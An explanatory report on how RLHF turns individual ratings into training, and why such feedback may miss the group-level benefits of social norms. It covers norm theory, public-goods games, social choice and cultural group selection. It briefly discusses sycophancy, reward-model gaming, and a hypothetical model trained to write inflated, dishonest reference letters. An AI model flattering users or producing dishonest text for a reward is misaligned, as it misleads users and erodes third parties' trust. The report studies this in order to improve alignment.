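# Individual rater feedback and the group-level functions of human norms

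## Raters, norms and what it means for a norm to serve a group

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Chatbot developers use it to make answers more helpful, less harmful or more pleasant to read. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer people prefer. Each judgment comes from one person and concerns answers to one request.

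Many social standards, such as paying one's share, telling the truth or rebuking a cheat, may do most of their good when a whole group keeps them, and a single instance may show little of that good. If so, a model that learns from judgments of single outputs might learn these standards badly. Whether it does depends on how the ratings are used in training, what a norm is, and what a norm does for the people who keep it.

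### How ratings become training

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, people rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people have ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a program that can score any output, and finally adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Coyne calls the people who do the ranking annotators and other writers call them labelers, but this report uses "raters" for both.

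The step from rankings to scores rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It treats each item as having a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ and $y'$ for two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an answer. The chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

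The predicted chance that one answer beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding ten to every score would not change these chances, so a score only measures how good an answer is relative to others.

To find the scores, developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. They feed it pairs in which a rater chose one answer, $y_c$, and rejected another, $y_r$. For each pair they compute a loss,

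$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. Raters often grade how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have commonly reduced the grade to a record of which answer won.

The language model itself comes next. Its training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty:

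$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for moving them. The penalty is needed because the scores only approximate what people want, and a model optimized too hard for them tends to produce answers that score well for bad reasons.

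In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next. For example, a robot that knocks over a cup must then deal with the spill. Standard RLHF works differently, and the difference matters a great deal for norms. As Lambert points out, developers draw the requests from a fixed dataset, the whole answer receives one score, and the episode ends there. Developers can treat a long conversation as several linked steps, but the mathematics still doesn't represent what other people do once they learn how the model answers. Such effects can influence training only through the rater's judgment when comparing $y$ with $y'$.

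RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers now train on the result of that check, and AI models supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Some methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Coyne also observes that the methods without a reward model raise almost all the same questions about the raters.

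Those people can be first-party or third-party raters. A first-party rater is a user who rates a response they received. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers its users several pictures for each request, and the company trains on which one they pick. A third-party rater judges a response given to other people, or a dispute between them. A paid worker who compares two answers to a stranger's question is a third-party rater. Lambert describes the data as coming from both paid work and consumer use, with professional workforces producing the datasets for the most popular language models.

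Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a request should also rate the answer. The worry is sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. Someone who asks for advice about their own quarrel has a stake in the answer. Having someone else rate it removes that stake but makes long conversations impractical to collect, because somebody has to keep the conversation going in real time. A paid worker who invents a request and then rates the reply is formally the recipient but has no quarrel of their own.

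### What a social norm is

A social norm is a shared standard of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made this idea exact. On the account in Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

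- they believe that enough other people follow it (empirical expectations);
- they believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps stand ready to punish a breach or reward compliance (normative expectations).

"Enough" varies from person to person. One member may give up on a rule after seeing a few breaches, while another may hold on much longer. It also follows that a norm can exist while nobody acts on it. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. Turnbull hardly ever saw anyone return a favour, yet the norm of returning favours explains why the Ik mended their roofs at night.

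The two conditions distinguish a norm from a habit or an ordinary preference, neither of which depends on other people. Bicchieri brushes her teeth in the morning and would continue if everyone else stopped, and a liking for mint toothpaste is just as independent. People may also follow a norm they dislike. Bicchieri suggests that many women who wear a veil may dislike it, and that each may wear it because she believes the others expect it of her. A survey of what these women would personally choose would then give the opposite result from a survey of what they think their neighbours approve of.

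Moral principles also differ from social norms in that people hold to them whatever others do, at least in normal times. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, proposes a test based on whether other people's behavior is an acceptable excuse. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable thing to say, while a soldier who murders prisoners cannot plead that the rest of the unit did it too. Bicchieri concedes that the sharpness of this distinction is debatable, and she bases it on people's attitudes to a rule rather than on the rule itself. The same rule against lying can therefore be a moral principle for one person and a social norm for another, and a rater who marks an answer down as dishonest does not record which it was.

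People can act on the conditions without being aware of them. Most people tell the truth most of the time without thinking about it. Bicchieri suggests finding out whether their honesty is conditional by asking if they would still tell the truth in a world where everybody systematically lied. Some would say that doing so would be foolish, and would only then discover that their honesty had depended on other people's.

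Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, count a behaviour as normative when a widely shared and conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. Their account also covers norms that nobody can put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. It defines norms by what people do to each other, whereas Bicchieri defines them by what people believe about each other. On both views, a norm is a fact about a population, and one person's conduct is at best a sample of it.

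### A public-goods game

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which private interest and common interest pull apart. Economists study such situations with the public-goods game. A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys, whether or not they helped to pay for it. In the game each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all the players. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who had language models play a version of it, write the payoff of player $i$ as

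$$\pi_i=(e-c_i)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j$$

where $e$ is the number of tokens each player starts with, $c_i$ is what player $i$ contributes, $N$ is the number of players and $\alpha$ is the multiplier, which must be greater than 1 and smaller than $N$.

In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If players give either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

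| Players who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player who contributes ends up 12 tokens poorer than he or she would have been by keeping everything. When the other three contribute, the choice is between 32 and 44, and when none of them does it is between 8 and 20. A player who cares only about tokens therefore gives nothing. If all four reason like this they finish with 20 each, though they could have had 32. The player who takes home 44 while the other three get 24 is a free rider, someone who enjoys a public good without contributing to it. (Real people usually start by contributing a fair amount, and then contribute less as the rounds go by.)

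Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* that a norm of contributing turns this kind of game into a coordination game for those who follow the norm. Followers prefer to contribute as long as they expect others to contribute and believe that others expect it of them. There are then two stable outcomes, one where everyone contributes and one where no one does, and people's expectations determine which one occurs. Universal contribution is fragile because a follower who sees someone defect may revise their expectations and stop contributing.

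Players can also pay to defend the norm. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. (Players get extra tokens for punishing, which the sums here leave out.) Suppose one of the three contributors spends five tokens on punishing the free rider. The free rider falls from 44 to 29, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have brought, and so has a reason to contribute next time. The punisher finishes with 19, one token less than if nobody had contributed. The other two contributors keep their 24, and if the free rider contributes in the next round, they get 32 without having paid for the punishment. This is a mild form of second-order free riding, in which players follow the norm but leave others to pay for enforcing it.

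### What a norm can do for a group

A norm has a group-level function when it brings a benefit that comes from many people following it, not from any single act. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) surveys theories that credit norms with such benefits, including raising welfare, repairing market failures and sparing people the cost of bargaining. It also gives the standard objections that a useful effect does not explain how a norm arose and that many norms are wasteful or cruel. Attributing a function to a norm makes a causal claim, which may be false. The functions below are possible ones, and they differ a good deal in how much of them an onlooker could detect in one act.

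Coordination is the simplest way a norm can serve a group. Everyone is safer if all drivers keep to the same side of the road, and it hardly matters which side. (Bicchieri would call this a convention, because nobody gains by breaking it.) An onlooker on a busy road can easily see what is wrong with one car on the wrong side. The benefit of other coordinating rules is harder to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, in which two people regularly want different things but would rather act together than apart. They can bargain with threats and promises every time, or they can agree to take turns. Someone who judged a single occasion would see one person get their way and the other give in, and might well call it unfair, because taking turns is fair and prevents quarrels only over a series of occasions.

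The benefit of contributing to a public good is harder to notice in a larger group. In the game above, an onlooker who knows the rules can work out that a contribution of 20 tokens leaves the giver 12 worse off and brings 8 to each of the other three. In a group of 1,000 with the same multiplier, the 20 tokens still become 32, but each member receives only 0.032 of a token and the giver loses almost all 20. The giver's sacrifice is as easy to see as before, but no recipient could feel the benefit. Paying taxes, voting and keeping a river clean are all closer to the large-group case.

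Enforcement looks worse still when someone sees it in isolation. The punishment in the example destroyed 20 tokens, five of the punisher's and 15 of the free rider's, and created none. All of its value comes from what people do later, when the free rider reforms and others who might have been tempted hold back. Economists would call this an equilibrium effect, meaning the part of a rule's effect that comes from people changing their behaviour in response to it. An onlooker who knows what the target did may judge that a rebuke was deserved without seeing that it works. Opinions about what is deserved also vary from place to place. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) reports that "metanorms", a society's informal rules about how to punish breaches of its other rules, differ substantially between societies.

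Norms also help keep a practice trustworthy. People can take most statements at face value because most speakers are honest, and everyone relies on that trust, including the occasional liar. One comforting lie does almost nothing to weaken it and may do the hearer some good. But if comforting lies became common, people would soon stop believing them, and the lies would no longer comfort anyone. A first-party rater who receives a pleasing falsehood about their own poem or illness may notice only that it is pleasing, while a third-party rater with time to check may notice that it is false and mark it down. Neither can see from that one answer how widespread lying would slowly erode trust, which is the reason to defend honesty as a general practice. A third party who penalizes the lie is usually applying a rule learned long ago.

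The last function belongs to rules that seem to have no use. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from what it calls silly rules. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, while following a silly rule, such as a dress code, directly benefits no one. The people who live by silly rules need not find them silly. The paper's main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows, smoke every part of them including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine hunting trips, of which the hunters used nine. One man made his arrows much longer than the others and put bright feathers on them. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who did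 not socialize with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that groups spend effort on silly rules because these rules give people information. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a group needs to know whether its members will step in when someone breaks an important rule, but serious breaches may be too rare to show this. Small rules about dress or feathers come up all the time, and each occasion shows whether bystanders still care if people follow the rules.

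They tested the idea in simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, a potential rule-breaker faces a victim and a bystander, and obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. A silly rule has no effect on the victim's payoff. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signaling that they are punishers. Agents use what they observe to update their estimate of how many punishers there are, and can leave the group permanently. Staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones.

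When 60% of the agents were punishers and everyone was already confident of it, silly rules were a burden. At a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while groups with few kept their size. Silly rules helped when the researchers lowered the agents' confidence without changing the true number of punishers, and made the signalling cost very low. About three quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions concerned silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Where silly rules were rarer, the groups that survived did so only after losing most of their members. In a third test, the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, so membership was no longer worthwhile. Groups with many silly rules then broke up soonest, which was the right response.

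Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a second possible benefit: practice at enforcement. Their agents learned by trial and error to gather berries of 24 kinds, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only 100 steps later and cut the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1, so agents could hardly connect the harm with its cause. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the berry. In a second condition, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever punished that agent gained points overall. These agents learned to punish violators and then to avoid the berry. In a third condition, a harmless berry was also taboo. This gave agents more violations to practise on, and they ate less poison throughout. They also kept punishing accurately,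 while some of the populations with a single taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent.

The group's gain was modest. Total reward was higher with the extra taboo only in the middle stages of learning, because needless punishment itself lowers reward. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the rules and did not show how rules arise. More importantly here, neither simulation contains much of a second-order problem. In the earlier model some agents were punishers by nature, and in the berry game an agent that punished a marked offender made a net gain of 15 points. So the two studies show how pointless-looking rules could support enforcement in a group where some members already have a reason to enforce rules.

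Köster and colleagues compare the poison taboo with a real custom. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize, and they generally explain it only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can kill. This benefit is as hard to see in a single act as the benefit of a silly rule, but here the reason is that it takes a long time to appear. It goes to each person who eats the maize, so a researcher could find it by following one household for long enough. That method would not reveal the benefit of a silly rule, if there is one, because that benefit consists in what the rest of the village learns about its own members.

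Someone who sees a single breach of a silly rule can notice very little, because by definition it harms nobody directly. An onlooker from the same community may feel that something is off, while an outsider will just see a man with long arrows and bright feathers. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 invented norms that are similarly arbitrary, such as writing more than 400 words, to test whether language models can learn a community's rules from its interactions alone. The norms were chosen so that their content would not help a model comply, and it would have to learn from how the community behaved.

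Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. An AI system that did so would relax speed limits as readily as dress codes when it could not fully follow both. But they also worry that if many artificial agents join human groups and ignore the silly rules, people will have fewer chances to see whether rules are still enforced, which might have the same effect as dropping some of the silly rules. They left that question to later research.

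## The argument that individual feedback misses such norms

The worry that training on individual ratings loses part of what norms do for a group rests on several steps, and a reader may accept some of them and reject others. In full, the argument is:

1. Some norms bring benefits that no single act of keeping them shows.
2. People who keep these norms often do not know about the benefits, or do not weigh them.
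3. A rating records what one person notices in one output.
4. Pooling more ratings does not restore what each of them leaves out.
5. Optimizing a model for a score erodes whatever the score omits.
6. The loss matters.

If all six hold, a model trained on individual ratings will follow such norms less well than the people who rated it, and the groups that use it will be worse off.

No single source contains the whole argument. The claim about people's knowledge of their own customs comes from anthropology and the theory of cultural evolution. The claim about pooling comes from voting theory, and the closest parallel to the claim about optimization is in the economics of incentives.

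*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) comes closest to the core of this argument. The paper compares the reward an engineer gives a robot with a contract between people, because neither can cover every case in advance. Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases, because she can predict how other people would react if she broke it. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes has no reason to do the same. The paper concludes that teaching machines a community's norms is a different research program from teaching them individuals' preferences, because norms are lasting patterns that come out of many people's interactions and "will not be reducible to preferences".

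*Reading the Room* applies this point to current training methods, arguing that RLHF and related methods, even those meant to represent many points of view, align a model to individuals or to aggregations over individuals rather than to group dynamics. This is close to the claim about pooling, but the paper states it in only one sentence, and its experiment with invented norms tests something else. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) also argued against extracting people's preferences and building them into AI systems. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for systems that can detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them, and adjust. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield contributed to all four of these works, so they amount to a single line of thought.

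Großmann (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that alignment does not generally compose, meaning that AI systems that each behave as intended can still form a harmful collective because of how they interact with each other and with human institutions. This supports the idea that good single outputs can add up to a bad result, but it has little to do with raters.

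People may not know what their norms do for them, as with the custom of cooking maize with ash. Leibo and colleagues describe how a group might avoid poisonous plants because its members consider them sacred to the gods. (They think selection among groups explains much of why such customs tend to suit their surroundings.) A rater from that group could report that eating the plant is wrong but not that it is deadly. Such ignorance supports the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because people may know what a norm is for and still leave that out when they judge a single case.

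### A thousand reference letters

Suppose 1,000 people are applying for jobs, and each needs a letter from a referee. An inflated letter, one that praises the applicant beyond what the referee believes, gains its applicant 10 points. It also makes employers trust letters a little less, which costs each of the 1,000 applicants 0.02. If $k$ of the letters are inflated, the applicants end up with

$$\text{inflated letter: } 10-0.02k \qquad\qquad \text{honest letter: } -0.02k$$

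An applicant who switches from an honest letter to an inflated one gains 10 points and loses 0.02, for a net gain of 9.98 no matter how many others have already switched. If all 1,000 applicants switch, each gains 10 points but loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and ends up 10 points worse off than if every letter had been honest. With 300 inflated letters, the applicants who have them are still 4 points better off than if every letter were honest. They too become worse off only when more than 500 letters are inflated.

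This is the public-goods game again, with honesty as the contribution. It arises whenever the private gain is larger than the applicant's own share of the loss but smaller than the total loss to everyone, and here 10 lies between 0.02 and 20. In a field of 400 applicants, universal inflation would lose each person only 8 points in trust, leaving everyone 2 points better off. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a letter alone whether it belongs to a harmful practice or a harmless one, because the text, the private gain and the tiny loss to each person are the same in both groups.

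Suppose a developer collects ratings for a model that drafts such letters. For each applicant, raters see an honest draft and an inflated one, and choose the better answer to the referee's request. In all thousand cases, the raters judge the drafts by what they do for the applicant and prefer the inflated one by nearly 10 points. The reward model learns to score inflated letters higher, and the language model learns to write them.

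The loss also matters more when many referees use the same model. A human referee who inflates adds one inflated letter, and the practice spreads only as fast as other referees copy it. A model that has learned to inflate does so for everyone who asks, so a group whose referees all use it could go from a few inflated letters to a thousand when a new version comes out.

### What raters bring with them

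The letter example assumes that raters think only of the applicant. Many real raters would mark the inflated draft down as dishonest, and this is the most serious objection to the claim that a rating records what one person notices in one output.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that when raters compare answers for developers, they typically apply standards such as harmlessness rather than express their own preferences as users. A machine can then learn an approximation of those standards from their choices. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that developers can ask raters to act like jurors, who apply a rule they have been given, rather than voters, who say what they want. If the instructions say that answers must be honest, the honest letter can win every comparison without any rater thinking about employers' trust.

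Raters may also defend norms on their own initiative. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier findings that annotators who believe a system will learn from their answers sometimes override their own judgments to instil norms they consider desirable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* itself gives a reason to expect norms to show up in ratings, since it holds that when an act matters to the group, a person's preference about it already comes from guessing how the community would respond.

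So the third premise is too strong. A more defensible version is that a rating can convey the content of a norm without the reasons for it, and only if the rater already holds the norm and thinks it applies. The vase is an easy case because nearly everyone has a rule against breaking other people's things.

Even when raters bring their norms with them, their feedback can still miss some norms. Raters weigh a norm against whatever they can see, and as Lambert notes, preference data can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. Raters may also have no rule for a new situation. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) separates two ways in which an AI system can harm society while serving its operator. The operator may break an existing norm, or existing norms may fail to cover a new kind of side effect that AI makes possible. Raters' norms can help with the first problem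 but are much less likely to help with the second, since a norm against it may not exist yet.

### Why a better voting rule would not help

Most research on pooling ratings starts from disagreement among raters, which is common. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had groups of three people in Malaysia judge answers to 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority supported more than one answer, so a method that keeps only one discards others that most people accepted.

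Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model trained on conflicting ratings ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative, provided it has unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

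Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average welfare such pooling can lose. They assume that user $i$ has a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each answer to a request, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big)$. The larger $s$ is, the more reliably users pick the answer that is better for them. The distortion of a training method is then the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of

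$$\frac{\text{best average utility any permitted model could give}}{\text{average utility of the model the method produces}}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method never loses anything.

Some loss is unavoidable, because a comparison is a poor measure of how much someone cares. Take $s=5$. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The comparisons come out almost exactly even, though A gives an average utility of 0.20 and B only 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

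$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $s=5$. An alternative to RLHF called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that holds its own in comparisons against any permitted rival, reaches this limit. RLHF can do far worse. Once the penalty for moving away from the original model comes into play, its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) softened that result in a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the model gave before this stage of training. Where the two match, RLHF with a cap on its scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. According to the paper's plain-language summary, RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

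Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask who gains and who loses from RLHF. Under their assumptions, RLHF has the same effect on people's expected welfare as drawing a rater at random for each request and following that rater's choice. Using data from 2,387 people who compared language-model answers, they calculate that RLHF would leave some of them worse off than choosing between the answers by coin toss. They also show how a developer could guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, though average welfare would be lower.

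All three papers deal with people who want different things from a model, but the raters of reference letters all want the same thing. Wojtowicz and colleagues call a method unanimous if, whenever everyone has identical preferences, it chooses what is best by those preferences. This property is hard to object to, yet every method that has it will choose inflation. Drawing a rater at random also leads to inflation, because any rater would choose it. A floor under welfare changes nothing, because nobody is being harmed according to the ratings. Measured one letter at a time, the trained model's distortion is also perfect, since the model gives people all the utility it could, yet each applicant ends up 10 points worse off.

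The mathematics of voting could represent the harm, but the vote lacks the necessary information. Suppose all 1,000 applicants voted on every letter, including other people's, and each knew how much it would harm them. Inflation would lose every vote by 999 to 1. Standard RLHF never collects votes from these bystanders. (Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss "externalities", but they mean the effect that including one person's preferences has on people with other preferences.) Their model also adds up welfare request by request, so it could represent a steady loss of 0.02 per letter but not a sudden collapse in trust after 600 letters.

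Asking the bystanders might not be enough either, because an effect of 0.02 is hard to notice. If it counted as a difference of 0.02 in score, the logistic formula for comparisons implies that a bystander would prefer the honest letter 50.5% of the time. A developer would need around 40,000 comparisons to tell that apart from a coin toss. In principle, this counts against the fourth premise, since pooling ratings can reveal a signal that is very faint in each person. But if every rater leaves out the harm to other applicants, the average of a million ratings will leave it out too.

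### Unrepresentative raters and gamed scores

Two other well-known problems can look like this one. The first is that the raters may be the wrong people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not yield society's preferences. A better sample would fix that problem but not this one. In the letter example, the developer could replace the contractors with the 1,000 applicants, a perfect sample of the people affected, but each applicant judging his or her own letter would choose inflation.

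The second is gaming of the reward model, where hard optimization finds answers that score well for bad reasons. Großmann summarizes two results. Skalse and colleagues proved that optimizing a stand-in for the true reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that stronger optimization first improves performance on the intended standard and then worsens it. A developer can detect gaming by showing the optimized answers to people, who will dislike them. This check fails for the letters, because the reward model predicts the ratings correctly and a rater who sees the optimized letter approves of it.

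The fifth premise, that optimization erodes whatever the score omits, borrows some of its appeal from results like these, and it also needs a correction. With the notation used earlier for RLHF, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. If an honest and an inflated letter score equally, training doesn't change the odds between them, so a score that doesn't depend on honesty does not erode it. The model keeps whatever habits it absorbed from human writing. Honesty erodes when the inflated letter scores higher, and Halpern and colleagues warn that even a small advantage can have a large effect. If the inflated letter leads by 0.1, its odds rise by about 11% with $\beta=1$ and 148-fold with $\beta=0.02$.

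The same pattern appears in the economics of incentives. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* cites an argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom for paying teachers a fixed salary. If pay depended on test scores, which are easy to measure, teachers would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. They would neglect problem-solving because test preparation competes for their time. So optimization threatens a norm mainly where following it has a drawback that raters can see. This is true of honest letters, rebukes and contributions to a common fund, which burden identifiable people. It may not be true of an arbitrary dress code that raters are indifferent to, although real training adjusts many habits at once and could disturb that one by accident.

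### Four senses of "individual"

The complaint that feedback is "individual" may be about who judges, what they judge, whose interests they count, or whether they have seen the consequences. A developer could change any one of these alone, but only some of the changes would help with the letters.

| What changes | The new comparison | Preferred letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A stranger or a large panel chooses for the applicant's sake | Inflated: the applicant gains 9.98 |
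| What they judge | An applicant compares "inflate every letter" with "inflate none" | Honest: inflation costs the applicant 10 |
| Whose interests count | A rater adds up one letter's effects on all 1,000 applicants | Honest: one gain of 10 against a total loss of 20 |
| Whether they have seen the consequences | A rater waits to learn how the applicant fared | Inflated: the applicant did better |

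Replacing the rater does not help if the new one judges by the same criterion on behalf of the same person. Collecting feedback after the consequences are known does not help here either, though it helps with other problems. *RLHS* (2025) observes that ordinary feedback depends on the rater's guess about how an answer will turn out, which can teach a model to make things sound good. Its method simulates the outcome before collecting feedback, and the resulting models serve users' underlying interests better. For a reference letter, hindsight only strengthens the case for inflation, because the applicant got the job and the harm to everyone else is spread too thinly to see.

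Changing what people judge works even if they remain entirely selfish. An applicant choosing between a world where all 1,000 letters are inflated and one where none are will pick the honest world, to save 10 points. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) goes part of the way toward such a comparison. It describes a choice between two routes where preferring the better one can produce a worse model, because of what the model would do after training on that preference. A rater who foresaw this would have reason to prefer the other, slower route. That rater would be judging the model's future behavior as well as the output on the screen, but still wouldn't be considering how other people would respond to it.

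Counting everyone's interests also works, even when the rater judges one letter at a time. This resembles the distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* between direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, and social alignment, which also takes account of effects on others. A model that writes inflated letters is well aligned with its user but badly aligned with other job seekers. Counting everyone's interests is harder for the rater than comparing rules, because the rater must be impartial and know that each inflated letter harms a thousand strangers by 0.02 each. Comparing rules does not require impartiality, but the rater still has to know or guess what happens to trust when everyone inflates.

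The applicants in the example are all alike, which makes the rules easier to compare than they would be in practice. Suppose instead that an inflated letter gains 30 points for each of 100 weak candidates and only 5 for each of the other 900, with the same loss of trust as before. If every letter is inflated, the weak candidates end up 10 points better off and the others 15 points worse off. The raters would no longer all agree on the rule, and the developer would again have to decide how to combine their votes.

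## How selection among cultural groups could produce norms nobody designed

People can design a norm to produce a benefit they foresee, but a benefit to the group that nobody has noticed needs another explanation. The best-known candidate is cultural group selection, in which cultural traits spread because groups that have them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson developed the theory from the 1980s onward, and Henrich (2003) set it out for economists in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*.

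Groups first come to differ, largely by chance. People imitate each other imperfectly, plagues and disasters strike some places and not others, and the customs of neighbouring villages drift apart. Something must then keep the groups different even though people move and marry between them. Finally, groups with more useful norms gain ground. Henrich describes three ways in which they can do so:

- They raise more children than other groups, as early farmers probably did compared with hunter-gatherers. This takes thousands of years.
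- They defeat their rivals and scatter or absorb them. An estimate based on New Guinea suggests that a useful trait would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread everywhere in this way.
- People in less successful groups imitate people in more successful ones, which may take only decades or centuries.

Nobody has to understand this process for it to work. One group might happen on an efficient inheritance rule, another on a custom of putting up large buildings together, and a third on a kinship system that can raise a big army. If neighbours copy each of these, a single group can end up with all three without having planned them.

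### Selection between groups and within them

Free riders do better than contributors inside any one group, while groups with many contributors do better than groups with few. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s adds up the two effects. For a population divided into groups, it is

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar p=\operatorname{Cov}(w_j,p_j)+\operatorname{E}(w_j\,\Delta p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of cooperators in group $j$, $w_j$ is the factor by which the group grows in one period, and $\bar p$ and $\bar w$ are the population averages. The first term on the right is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second is the average change within groups, weighted by group growth, and it is negative when free riders outcompete cooperators. Growth means offspring in genetic evolution, but in cultural evolution it means influence, which a group can also gain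 when outsiders adopt its habits.

Suppose 80% of people cooperate in one group of 100 and 20% cooperate in another. The first group grows by a factor of 1.8 and the second by 1.2. Across both groups, 50% of people cooperate at the start. Whether that share then rises or falls depends on how far cooperation falls inside each group.

| Fall inside each group | Cooperators in first group | Cooperators in second group | Overall share |
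|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 of 180 | 24 of 120 | 56% |
| 5 points | 135 of 180 | 18 of 120 | 51% |
| 10 points | 126 of 180 | 12 of 120 | 46% |

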